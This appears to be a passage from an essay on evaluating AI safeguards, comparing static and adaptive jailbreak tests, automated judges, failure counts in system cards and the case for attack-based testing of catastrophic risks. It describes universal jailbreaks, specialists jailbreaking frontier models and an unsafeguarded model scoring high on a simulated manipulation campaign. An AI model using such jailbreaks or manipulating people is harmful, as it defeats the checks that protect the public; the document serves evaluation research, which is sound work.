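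The September card covers static and adaptive tests of the same models, which is the kind of data a validation study needs. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed in November. A few models from one developer can't establish a correlation, but OpenAI could add evidence by publishing both scores for every release. It could also report the two halves of the static test separately. A model that did much better against the familiar attacker than against the unfamiliar one would probably have learned to resist particular attacks more than attacks in general.

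In a simulated influence campaign, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range of one of Anthropic's risk thresholds for manipulation. Anthropic appropriately classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people.

Outside evaluators do more to protect their tests and check their judges. Maple and colleagues calibrated their automated judges against human labels and found that the judges tended to flag safe answers as unsafe. They keep their attacks confidential but let authorised auditors and trusted researchers examine the evidence.

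Developers still often leave out basic counts. Kaur reviewed nine documents they published between 2023 and 2025. Only one result gave exact numbers of failures and trials for a yes-or-no measure of harm, and none of the documents reported how much similar prompts tended to fail together. Exact counts can also be ambiguous. Anthropic's card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew an answer more harmful than a standard refusal, but Anthropic had sampled five answers per prompt, so readers can't work out what share of answers were harmful.

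### Catastrophic risks

There is a strong case for always running the attack-based test when a model might help someone kill many people or disable critical infrastructure. A few days of chip time, or even several weeks of expert work, is small compared with the harm from missing a serious weakness.

A frontier model also probably has a weakness, since Davies and the UK AI Security Institute have jailbroken every one they tested. Suppose specialists can break 95% of frontier models, and a cheap test passes 80% of those and all of the rest. A pass would lower the chance that specialists can break the model only from 95% to about 94%.

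Cheap metrics may also measure the wrong thing. Most score single answers, but building a weapon takes help with many steps. A model could have a low failure rate on separate requests and still reliably help anyone who finds a universal jailbreak.

The main objection is that few people have the skills to run these tests, and small developers may not be able to hire them. One answer is to exempt models that have no search tools and score close to chance on hazardous-knowledge questions even after fine-tuning, since such models probably contain too little hazardous knowledge to help an attacker much.
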